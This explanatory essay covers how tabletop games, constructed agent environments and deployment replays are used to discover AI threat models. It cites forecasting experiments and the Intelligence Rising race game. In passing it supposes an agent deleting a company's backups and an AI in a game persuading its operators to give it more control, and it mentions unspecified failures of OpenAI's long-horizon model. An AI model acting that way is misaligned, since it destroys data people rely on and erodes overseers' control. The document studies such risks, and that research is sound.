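# Using simulations to find overlooked AI threats and possible remedies

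## Threat models and the kinds of simulation used to look for them

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about, including who or what causes it and by which steps. *Threat Models (AI)*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines it more loosely as a story of how a risk plays out. Analysts usually develop threat models on paper, asking what a system can do, who might misuse it and what it might do unprompted, then working out the consequences. AI companies also work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer's commitment to hold periodic threat-modelling exercises and to describe the steps that would lead to each catastrophic outcome.

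Simulation is another way to look for threat models. People, AI models or programs act in an imagined or reconstructed situation, and a person, a rule or a model determines what happens next. The hope is that a run will reveal a path to harm that nobody had written down. *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, an online post, sketches a role-playing game in which the players take the role of a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one of the post's self-described fantasies of success, the game "leads to some new threat models being discovered".

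### What a threat model contains

In his talk slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides an AI threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model describes how that system then leads to catastrophe. Shah argues that a solution needs the development model in order to apply to real systems, and that the risk model helps people find solutions in the first place.

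Shah's own example is "bad generalization". In its development model, engineers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. In its risk model, the world changes, for example through a pandemic, and the system uses its general reasoning to adapt. It still has a large effect but no longer does what people want. Having both models lets Shah propose remedies, such as searching during training for cases where the system generalizes badly, or having it fall back on a safe default in unfamiliar circumstances. The older picture of AI as a utility maximizer, an agent that seeks power and resources to achieve whatever goal it has, includes a clear risk model but no development model, and Shah gives no estimate of how likely such a system is.

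Risk managers often use the term more narrowly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modeling as scenario building, which maps the causal path from a hazard to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which assigns that path a likelihood and a severity. They reserve "threat modeling" for paths that usually include an adversary who intends harm, such as a cybercriminal. The wider sense is more useful here because nobody intends harm in a case like bad generalization.

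A failure mode is one specific way a system, an institution or a plan goes wrong. It becomes part of a threat model once somebody supplies the steps before and after it. A candidate intervention is a measure proposed against a threat but not yet shown to work. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) describes two targets for such measures, an AI system's affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and its permissions (its authorisation to use them). For example, cutting an agent's internet connection removes an affordance, while requiring a human signature before it pays an invoice narrows a permission.

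OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks and saw failures that its existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. In the terms used here, the unwanted actions were failure modes and the new measures were candidate interventions. Restoring access does not by itself show that the measures worked.

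### Who supplies the behaviour

Simulations of AI threats differ most in where the behaviour comes from. In a role-playing game, people play governments, companies or AI systems and announce what they do. A facilitator or a set of rules then decides what follows, which is called adjudication. The usual form is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which players decide how to act as a scenario unfolds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Intelligence Rising, about a race to build advanced AI, and places tabletop exercises between two other formats. A decision game takes an hour or two, and players mostly answer questions about a prompt, often without adjudication. A full-scale wargame runs for days and can take a year to plan.

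Language models can also replace the human players. Each model receives a role and a description of the situation and writes its move in natural language, and a person or another model adjudicates. This suits the more open-ended wargames because, as Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues observe in *Shall We Play a Game?*, their players already state moves in natural language and their adjudicators already propose outcomes.

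In a constructed environment, the AI acts only as itself. Researchers build a setting, such as the email and files of an invented company, give an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) a task there, and record what it does. Replay uses past conversations with a released model instead of an invented setting. Developers cut each conversation off after a user message, let an unreleased model write the next reply, and examine the replies. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this deployment simulation.

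The same language model can therefore play either a person, such as a defence minister, or itself. Its move as a minister is a guess about what a person would do, and a bad guess is an error in the simulation. When it plays itself, its move is the behaviour being studied. If a model playing a minister launches a missile, the finding may be about ministers or about language models, and readers can't tell which from the transcript alone.

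In games with human players, the AI's character comes from human beliefs. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had to decide how safe each advanced AI system turned out to be, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences between facilitators in how they did so. Such a game takes the nature of the AI as given and explores Shah's risk half, which concerns what firms and states do once the system exists. Constructed environments and replays use models produced by real training, so they bear on his development half, which concerns whether the way companies now build AI produces the behaviour in question. They stop well short of catastrophe, though, and someone still has to argue for the remaining steps.

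### Four uses

Simulations with the same kind of player can have different purposes. *AgentBnB* (2025) puts language-model agents into a browser version of *Backdoors & Breaches*, a tabletop exercise for teaching people to respond to cyberattacks. *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI* proposes using such agents to run 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames, in the hope of finding dangers nobody has thought of. Evidence that a simulation prepares people well is not evidence that it can produce new scenarios, or vice versa.

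There are four uses that people often run together: discovering a failure, estimating how often it will happen, testing a remedy and training the participants. A little notation separates discovery from estimation. Let *s* stand for a situation that an AI system may meet, P(*s*) for the probability of that situation in real use, and P(*F* | *s*) for the probability of failure *F* once the system is in it. The overall rate of failure is then the sum over all situations:

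P(*F*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*F* | *s*)

A constructed environment measures P(*F* | *s*) for a situation the experimenter chose. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups in 30 of 100 runs of a scenario built to tempt it. The failure is real, and 30% is a fair estimate for that scenario, but the rate in ordinary use could be close to zero, since nobody has measured how often such a situation arises. A replay draws its situations from real conversations, so the share of bad replies approximates the whole sum if future use resembles past use and the failure is common enough to show up in the sample. A role-playing game doesn't measure how often a situation arises or how often it leads to failure, but it can supply an *s* that was missing from the list.

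Williams and colleagues separate discovery from estimation. They first audit the new model's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on their list, then freeze the list and the method of measurement, and only then count how often each kind occurs. They leave stress tests of very rare situations to older, hand-built evaluations. The Hoover Institution, which is assembling an open archive of wargames, says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why a given outcome came about.

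Testing a remedy requires running the same situation with and without it, enough times that chance does not explain the difference. This is fairly easy with software agents but hard with people, who remember the crisis from the last session and whose time is expensive. RAND Europe lists the stress-testing of strategies among the purposes of gaming. A single session can reveal that a plan fails, but it provides much weaker evidence that a plan works. William Schwabe wrote in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (1994) that gaming "is not a solution method" and that its output is increased understanding.

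Training succeeds if participants act better afterwards, even if the scenario contained nothing new. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, according to its designers, who think its open range of actions also makes it useful for exploring possible futures. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of the Center for Gaming at the RAND Corporation, warns that open role-playing games used for education can deeply reinforce wrong lessons. Vivid memories of a session are therefore weak evidence that the threat it portrayed is real.

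### Bartels's four types of policy game

Bartels divides games that inform policy into finer categories in a 2020 review that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. These categories match the four uses only roughly.

| Type of game | What it does | Nearest use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System exploration | Draws out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may evolve | Discovering a failure |
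| Alternative conditions | Compares decisions made under different conditions | Testing a remedy, if the remedy is what varies |
| Innovation | Looks for options that break with the status quo | Proposing a remedy, which still needs a test |
| Evaluation | Judges players' actions against a standard | Testing a plan, or checking what training achieved |

None of the four types in the table estimates frequency. The table also leaves out training, because all four types exist to collect data and Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat teaching as a separate purpose. The difference between proposing a remedy in an innovation game and testing it matters most for AI policy, where a session can easily end with the players agreeing on a treaty or an emergency power. To learn whether this candidate intervention helps, researchers would have to run further games in which some groups have the intervention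 and others do not, or look for evidence outside games.

A single session is also a limited source of new ideas. The standard success story is the series of games at the US Naval War College between the world wars, which influenced the tactics of the Pacific campaign. Bartels, who looked at cases of this kind, attributes the innovation to many runs with varied scenarios, roles and rules, and to staff who spent years analysing the results between runs. According to *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame*, a guide for the officials who commission games, a session tends to produce only topics for later analysis if its question is broad, and more specific hypotheses if its question is focused.

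### What "overlooked" can mean

Claiming to have found an overlooked threat implies a claim about who had overlooked it. Terje Aven's *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) sorts extreme surprises into three types. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's report *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a main contributor, illustrates these types for people who work on oil platforms.

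Some events are unknown to everyone, including scientists. The association's example is a new type of virus. Other events are known to specialists but missing from the plans of the people at risk. The association illustrates this with a container that people drink water from every day and that one day holds a toxic liquid. The analysts who assessed the container had not considered this liquid because they had never heard of it, though other specialists had. A third kind of event is known but underestimated. In another version of the container example, the analysts consider the liquid but rule it out on physical grounds because they are wrong about the conditions.

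Aven treats the three types separately because they call for different measures, and they also require different evidence. To show that a simulation revealed a threat unknown to everyone, researchers must search what people had already written and find no mention of it. To show that a threat was known to specialists but absent from plans, they need the plans. To show that a threat was underrated, they need an earlier estimate and a reason from the simulation to raise it, which a dramatic session does not provide by itself. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in their games, and they point to a RAND report on preventing it. Such thefts may have surprised players, but they did not surprise security specialists. Similarly, OpenAI describes the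 failures of its long-running model as novel, but it documents only that its own tests had missed them, and somebody elsewhere may have predicted them.

Whether an event is a surprise also depends on how closely one looks. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association observes that a major accident somewhere in the oil industry over ten years may be quite likely, while the accident on any one platform still takes its crew by surprise. Familiar failures can also combine in unexpected ways. In the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. A blowout was an obvious thing for a risk analysis to include, but analysts had probably not considered the sequence of familiar failures that occurred, in which staff misjudged pressure tests and missed signs of fluid entering the well, the diverter failed to lead the gas away, and the valve meant to seal the well did not seal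 it. A simulation that strings familiar AI failures together in an unfamiliar order should likewise count as finding something new, even if each failure had already been described in print.

Simulations can also hide threats if they have too little fidelity, meaning that they do not match the real situation closely enough. According to the association, it was generally accepted until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments supported this because they used too little gas. Later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open.

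## Why simulation might find what analysis misses, and experiments that bear on it

An analyst could in principle write down any path to harm that a simulation reveals. The best-known argument that simulations will still find paths the analyst misses comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy and later won a Nobel prize. In a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", he observed that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

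### Schelling's argument

A player in a game can be confronted with a move that somebody else thought of, but a lone analyst cannot. Schelling granted that games have other attractions. Players memorise the streets of Berlin faster than from a map, and they can try out policies they are not ready to propose seriously. But he thought ordinary analysis could in principle match these benefits.

Schelling had described the mechanism in 1964, in an exchange with Robert Levine and William Jones. Their drafts circulated through RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), and Levine republished them in 1991. Schelling counted an exercise as a game only if at least two separate groups made decisions and neither could see all of the other's plans or information. Under those conditions players misunderstand each other. For example, one side may move troops as a warning,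 and the other may respond as if an attack had begun. An analyst who writes both parts knows that the move was a warning and finds it hard to write the misreading. Schelling compared the analyst to an artist who hides a face in a picture. The artist can't stop seeing the face and can learn how obvious it is only by showing the picture to somebody else. The staff of an AI company who write a plan for shutting down a misbehaving system are in the same position. They know which signal should trigger the shutdown, so they need to involve other people to learn whether anyone else would recognise it.

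Some experiments suggest that people with different aims see different things in the same material. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, reviews several in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). In a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, participants given identical numbers made different forecasts depending on whether they were called cost analysts or sales analysts. In 1995, Babcock and colleagues asked people to read the same briefing on a legal dispute, half as the complainant's lawyers and half as the defendant's. The two groups gave different estimates of a fair judgment.

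Schelling's impossibility claim is true, but it doesn't show that games are needed. It applies to any one person, and any second person would help, including a colleague who reads the analyst's list and adds to it. The case for games depends on a stronger claim, that people who have to respond to each other come up with possibilities they would not have listed if simply asked.

The mechanism also works for only some kinds of omission. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, collect cases in which experts overlooked or misjudged a path to disaster. In one, dams and levees give people a false sense of security, which encourages them to build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is larger than before. An engineer who assumes that residents won't change their behavior will miss this, but a player acting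 as a property developer might well reveal it by building there. Another case is the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the control cables for separate safety systems ran too close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. Players would not have produced that failure unless someone in the room knew where the cables ran.

### The objection that a game returns only what went into it

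In the 1964 exchange, Levine complained that games combine "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from present events, with "ersatz people", meaning players who do not resemble the leaders they portray. The results then reflect the designers' scenario, the rules and the players' own habits. Jones replied that designers could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. Jones claimed only to know of no method that inspired more confidence than games.

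A simulation can produce something new even though the objection is correct about the inputs. Mathematicians learn from proofs, although a proof contains nothing that was not already implicit in the axioms. In a game, the inputs are also spread over several people. One player knows how a ministry handles an emergency, another knows how an AI company negotiates with its investors, and neither knows what happens when the ministry and the company have to deal with each other. The players cannot produce a fact that none of them knows and that the rules do not generate. A game between people is therefore a plausible way to find a threat that specialists know about but planners have left out, or a new sequence of familiar failures. It is a poor way to find something unknown to everyone. The objection is weaker when a real AI model acts as itself, because the experimenters choose the setting but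 do not write the model's behaviour.

Edward Parson, who works on environmental policy and negotiation, accepts the objection for some uses of games and rejects it for others. In a 1996 chapter, which the blog post *Parson* (2007) summarises, Parson assesses four purposes:

- **Experimentation.** Parson finds games unsuitable for most experiments, because nobody can repeat a complex game often enough or hold enough of it constant.
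- **Instructing decision makers.** This works only if the designers have built true and important insights into the game, and if practical matters that the participants understand better than the analysts do not outweigh them.
- **Prompting creativity and insight.** Parson sees most of the value of past games here.
- **Integrating knowledge.** A game could combine the technical side of a problem with its politics and economics. Parson thinks this promising but found few games that had it as their main purpose.

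When a game is run as an experiment, the participants are subjects, and when it is run as a lesson, they are pupils, so in both cases the designers' assumptions go unchallenged. When the purpose is insight, participants are free to criticise the game itself. Parson therefore considers a sober debriefing essential, because participants then test what happened against their own knowledge and discuss the choices they did not make. On this view, a surprising move in a game is a suggestion, and it becomes a finding only after people who know the subject have tried to refute it.

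The debriefing is also important because playing through a scenario can make it seem probable when it is only plausible, which is another of Levine's worries. Slovic and colleagues describe the same effect outside games. People judge an event likely if they can easily imagine or recall it, so just discussing a rare hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Scientists who had raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s soon regretted it, because people in the public debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

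### RAND's two Cold War games

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game about the Cold War, with opposite results. The history *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs both games from the archives.

The mathematicians' game came first, in 1954. Olaf Helmer, one of its designers, hoped its outcome could be used to predict the consequences of American strategy. He wanted judgement to enter only when the designers set up the model, and described the human player as "something like an analogue computer". Each player represented a centre of power, and together they managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. The players traded, formed alliances, sponsored sabotage and fought, mostly in full view of one another. The rules set the damage from a hydrogen bomb in fixed percentages. Under one entry, an attack destroyed 50% of the target's capital and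 30% each of its population and military strength.

The players used nuclear weapons repeatedly. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and then a third player, an invented Middle East, occupied both. The final round covered about two years of imagined time and ended in atomic war.

The social scientists thought this design ridiculous and made their own, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took most of a month and included three senior diplomats from the State Department. Teams represented the American, Soviet and Western European governments. They were not limited to a list of moves, but referees could reject a move as unreasonable given a country's history or its actual weapons. Teams moved in secret through the referees, who could leak true or false information to the other side. A "Committee on Nature"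 supplied events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. No one used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism. The social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions, while the mathematicians' players faced only percentages. W. P. Davison, one of the social scientists, recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility" that made even advocates of bold policies cautious. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison can't establish it. As the history acknowledges, the mathematicians' players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits. The games also differed in who played, how long they had, what they could see of one another and what they had to do. The social scientists told most teams to act as their real governments would, and since neither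 the Soviet nor any Western European government had ever used a nuclear weapon, some of the restraint came from the instructions.

The pair does show that one organisation, studying one conflict within about two years, could get nuclear war or nuclear peace depending on how it designed the game. Anyone who had seen only one of the two would have been misled about how much the outcome depended on the design. The sceptics' objection therefore stands for the question of whether a crisis ends in nuclear war.

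The social scientists' game was a better source of possibilities. The Soviet team chose a "peaceful" foreign policy while it modernised its forces, and this strained NATO more than a threat might have. The European players questioned the whole plan for defending Europe and resisted heavy military spending. The discussions that followed produced an analysis of the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies, which participants judged one of the game's most useful products. The pressure on the alliance came from a separate team with separate aims, as Schelling's mechanism requires. However, the participants' satisfaction does not show whether RAND's analysts had already foreseen this pressure.

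Later games followed the social scientists' model, and their players were also restrained. Reid Pauly studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. To explain their restraint, players mostly cited deterrence, practicality and reputation, and they rarely called nuclear use immoral.

Players sometimes kept a game's designers from getting the result they wanted. In an interview recorded by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, a veteran of American government games in the early 1960s recalls that the organisers wanted to study escalation and fed the teams misinformation to provoke it, but that this rarely worked. In the veteran's view, senior officials could not bring themselves to be reckless even in play, and assumed that the Soviets were equally careful. That assumption is weak evidence of how careful the Soviets were.

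The same interview contains a better example of discovery. The American, British, French and German governments had agreed that a crisis would pass through stages, with certain decisions settled in advance for each stage, and they held a game to test the procedure. After two and a half days, everybody agreed that the procedure's main effect was to make the players argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, using the same arguments as before. People who share an understanding of the stages would find this flaw hard to see on paper. It could also affect an AI company's safety policy that ties emergency measures to predefined thresholds.

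### Whether people notice what a list leaves out

Schelling's argument would matter less in practice if analysts could sense that their lists were incomplete, because they could then leave a suitable margin for whatever was missing. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people can sense such gaps in 1978, using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches.

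Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students saw either the full tree or a version with three branches removed, and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. If students who saw the shorter tree had allowed for the missing branches, they should have added to "all other problems" the share that the other students gave those branches. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

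| Who, and which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel system or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

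People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. A further study repeated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics may have done slightly better. In their two pruned trees, the students moved 16% and 28% of the removed branches' share to "all other problems", while the mechanics moved 41%. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

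Ambiguous categories, as well as forgetting, may explain the result. Someone who thinks of a faulty ignition switch but sees no ignition branch might file it under "battery", which would shrink "all other problems" even though they had thought of the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the two explanations by asking people to generate causes and, in a separate step, to categorise them. They found that ambiguous categories contribute, but that the main problem is availability, the tendency to judge by what comes easily to mind.

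These experiments support Schelling's account of the problem but don't test his solution, because nobody in them played a game. Their findings also apply to games, since players briefed on three routes to disaster are also working from a pruned tree.

### Acting out a conflict and thinking about it

The best evidence on whether interaction adds anything comes from Green's forecasting experiments. Green took real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, disguised some of them, and asked different groups what the parties had eventually decided. Some people used only their judgement, game theorists (who study strategic choice mathematically) received the same material by e-mail, and others acted the conflict out.

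In the acted version, each participant read a description of one role, adopted it, and then read about the situation. Groups with one person per role negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In a pay dispute between nurses and hospital management, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The parties had to accept the mediator if they had not agreed within 30 minutes. Most role-players were students with no special knowledge of the conflict. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

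The 2002 paper covers six conflicts and combines Green's data with earlier results from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artists and government over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
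| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's response to a harmful product | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Game theorists forecast more accurately than role-players only in the drug company case, where every role-player sat on the same board and no opposing party was present. Some game theorists objected that the conflicts did not suit their methods, so Green added three of a kind they preferred. Green (2004) reports in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* that, across eight conflicts, 62% of 105 role-play forecasts (now called "simulated interaction") were right, compared with 31% of 102 forecasts by game theorists and 32% of 357 by students using unaided judgement.

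Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested whether role-players forecast well merely because they consider the other side's point of view, which an analyst can do alone. For nine conflicts, people thought through how each party would see the situation, without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students, classed as experts in the paper, were right in 31% of 101 forecasts, and second-year university students in 33% of 107. Guessing would have given 28%, while groups of novices who took the roles and interacted reached 60%. Of all the experiments described here, this comes closest to testing Schelling's mechanism, and the result favours it, since accuracy rose well above chance only when another person played the other side.

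Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, answers reviewers' criticisms of Green's first paper. They objected that there were too few game theorists (21 of the 558 approached took part), that time limits and other procedures varied, and that the researchers expected role-play to win. Armstrong replies that surveys of experts need only five to twenty people, and that the design mostly favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names. To address whether six conflicts were enough, he calculates that a gap this consistent would arise by chance about 3% of the time if role-play and game theory were equally accurate. He also checks whether the conflicts were unusually hard for unaided judgement and finds that role-play helped about as much on the easy ones.

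Most of these replies are sound, but Armstrong was not an independent judge. He had supplied much of the earlier data, handled the paper for the journal and told Green in advance that the journal would publish it if Green answered substantive concerns reasonably. Armstrong wanted somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the work. The main weakness is still the small number of conflicts, since the hundreds of forecasts covered only eight. The role-players also talked in groups, in some cases for an hour or more, while many of the unaided forecasters worked alone and more briefly, so some of the advantage may come from discussion rather than from opposed roles.

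For finding overlooked threats, it matters more that every forecaster chose from a list of possible decisions that always included the real one. Role-players negotiated freely but then had to match their result to the list. The experiments therefore test prediction, not whether a simulation can reveal a possibility that nobody had listed, and Green states that the methods' value for generating strategic ideas was outside the study. A test of discovery would withhold the list, give role-players and analysts equal time to produce as many outcomes as they could, and have judges check which set contained what really happened, without knowing which group had produced each set.

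The nearest thing to a discovery in Green's work is an anecdote. Before New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, the company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the competing generators in simulated trading. The behaviour that emerged was so far from what the executives expected that they ignored it. The general manager of electricity trading later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, and people remember exercises that came true better than those that did not. It also suggests that the more surprising a simulation's result is, the more easily the people who commissioned it can dismiss it.

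### How many runs it takes

A method that forecasts badly can still be good at finding possibilities, because a search has to succeed only once. In the artists' dispute, only 29% of role-plays reached the real outcome. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent groups would reach it is about 97%.

The general formula is short. Let *p* be the probability that a single run produces a given failure, and let *n* be the number of independent runs. One run lacks the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So

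P(the failure appears at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, their game about the race to build advanced AI. If the games are independent, a pathway that occurs in 10% of games has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 43. The chance is 89% for a pathway that occurs in 5% of games and 35% for one that occurs in 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100 pathway, the organisers would need 299 games, and for a 1-in-1,000 pathway they would need 2,995. Schelling remarked in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* that researchers would probably use games more if they did not demand so much time and energy, and the amount of both needed to find rarer pathways quickly becomes prohibitive.

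The formula also works backwards. Suppose that some pathway never appeared in the 43 games. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which 43 blank games would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)⁴³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.067

A pathway that nobody has seen in 43 games could therefore still occur in up to about 6.7% of such games, or one in fifteen, which is not reassuring for a catastrophe. This figure is a share of games, not of possible futures, so a pathway that the rules leave no room for will occur in 0% of games however likely it is in the world. The bound also assumes that observers notice every occurrence. If they recognise only half, the effective *p* is halved and the bound doubles to 13.4%.

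All of this assumes independent runs, and games that share facilitators and rules are not independent. For example, whether an AI system in a game talks its operators into giving it more control depends largely on whether the facilitator thinks it could. Suppose five facilitators ran all 43 games, and each either always lets this pathway happen or never does. The 43 games without it then amount to five observations, one per facilitator, and the upper bound rises from 6.7% to 45%.

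Using the same rules in every game similarly lowers the chance of seeing a pathway. Suppose the rules are equally likely to allow a pathway, in which case it occurs in 10% of games, or to exclude it. The average is 5%, so the simple formula gives an 89% chance of seeing it in 43 games. The true chance is 49%, because half the time the rules exclude the pathway from every game. If the organisers wrote two sets of rules, one of which allowed the pathway, and played at least 21 of the 43 games under that set, the chance of seeing it would return to about 89%.

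## Role-playing games about AI races and AI takeover

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their study of the game Intelligence Rising was the first to report results from using games to anticipate AI futures. The three people who facilitated all 43 games in the study also helped design Intelligence Rising and are among the paper's four authors, so their beliefs about AI could shape the results at several points.

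### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Four teams play, two as governments (usually the United States and China) and two as technology companies. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make the game much shorter had not worked.

Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, so it has to leave some problems alone. An action can be anything the players can describe, such as offering a treaty, launching a cyberattack or nationalising a company. The team also divides its research effort across a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. In the version used for the study, the tree has two lanes, one for progress in language and in modelling the world, and one for progress in reinforcement learning (learning by trial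 and error) in increasingly complex settings. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players can develop it as either a single agent that pursues goals or a broad set of AI services.

Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices together. A team can keep its policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then resolves those privately. The facilitator also tracks four quantities for each team: soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget. These affect whether an action succeeds, and the action in turn changes them. Some uses of AI bring predefined "concerns", which are harmful side effects that players can use actions to reduce.

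Suppose the Chinese team secretly tries to steal from an American company. In the same turn, the company puts all its effort into the next level of the tree, and the American government proposes a treaty to limit such research. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, rules that the theft succeeded, and tells only the Chinese team. The American team then negotiates, wrongly believing that its side is ahead. Schelling wanted games to produce misunderstandings like this, and the secrecy rule makes them likely.

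The facilitator still has to decide a great deal, such as whether a government can nationalise a company that resists. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this is hard to do in real time, because the subject ranges from speculative AI research to relations between great powers, and players may attempt anything.

### What the facilitators reported

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking the prominence of eleven themes, including espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Forms exist for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

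Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated, gave each of the other three their own completed forms as a reminder. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies had recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers. The findings are therefore what three facilitators remember and agree on, without counts of how often each event occurred.

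Thefts of model weights and research secrets were very common in the games. The rules encourage them because cyber power is one of only four tracked quantities, teams can act in secret, and the leader of a race always has something worth stealing.

Several teams also sometimes won the same game. The rules allow this because each team has its own victory conditions, though all teams lose together. A designer who believed that the first company to build advanced AI would take everything could have written rules that allowed only one winner.

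Governments that saw themselves losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, according to Axios. This result came more from the players, since the rules give governments hard power but don't tell them to use it against a company's product. Strategists have long known that a declining power may attack before its rival becomes too strong, but an AI company that sees a large lead as a source of safety could still leave this danger out of its plans. If so, one possible remedy is to promise the losers a share of the benefits early enough to give them a reason to wait.

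Companies also generally fell into a race, stressed safety when talking to governments, and often gave it low priority internally. Players chose this combination themselves, although one rule makes it easy by letting them hide their research from the government team.

At least one of the lessons nearly restates the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted early. They report that in most games companies did outpace governments, whose policies were mostly reactive and seldom innovative. The players could have acted earlier but did not, which is of some interest. But the designers decided how early governments had to act, and the same policies might have looked adequate with a slower technology tree.

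### What changed the facilitators' minds

Over the years, the facilitators grew more worried about military action by governments that were falling behind. They also changed their view of what concentrates power in AI. In 2019, they saw that the talented researchers gathering at DeepMind were attracting others, and they built the game around that. Later, access to computing power seemed more important, and the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic as competitors weakened the case that one company would end up with all the power.

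The facilitators changed their minds about computing power and competitors from watching the industry, and they support the change with facts about chipmakers and investment instead of events in games. The cause of their change of mind about military force is less clear. ChatGPT was released during the same period and public concern about AI rose sharply, so people who had never played might have become more worried too. To separate the effect of the games from the effect of these events, the facilitators would have had to write down their views before and after each game, or compare themselves with similar colleagues who did not play.

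The three facilitators also regularly exchanged lessons, as the authors acknowledge, so their reflections are not independent. If each facilitator either always or never allowed a given pathway, its absence from all 43 games would be compatible with a true rate of up to 63%.

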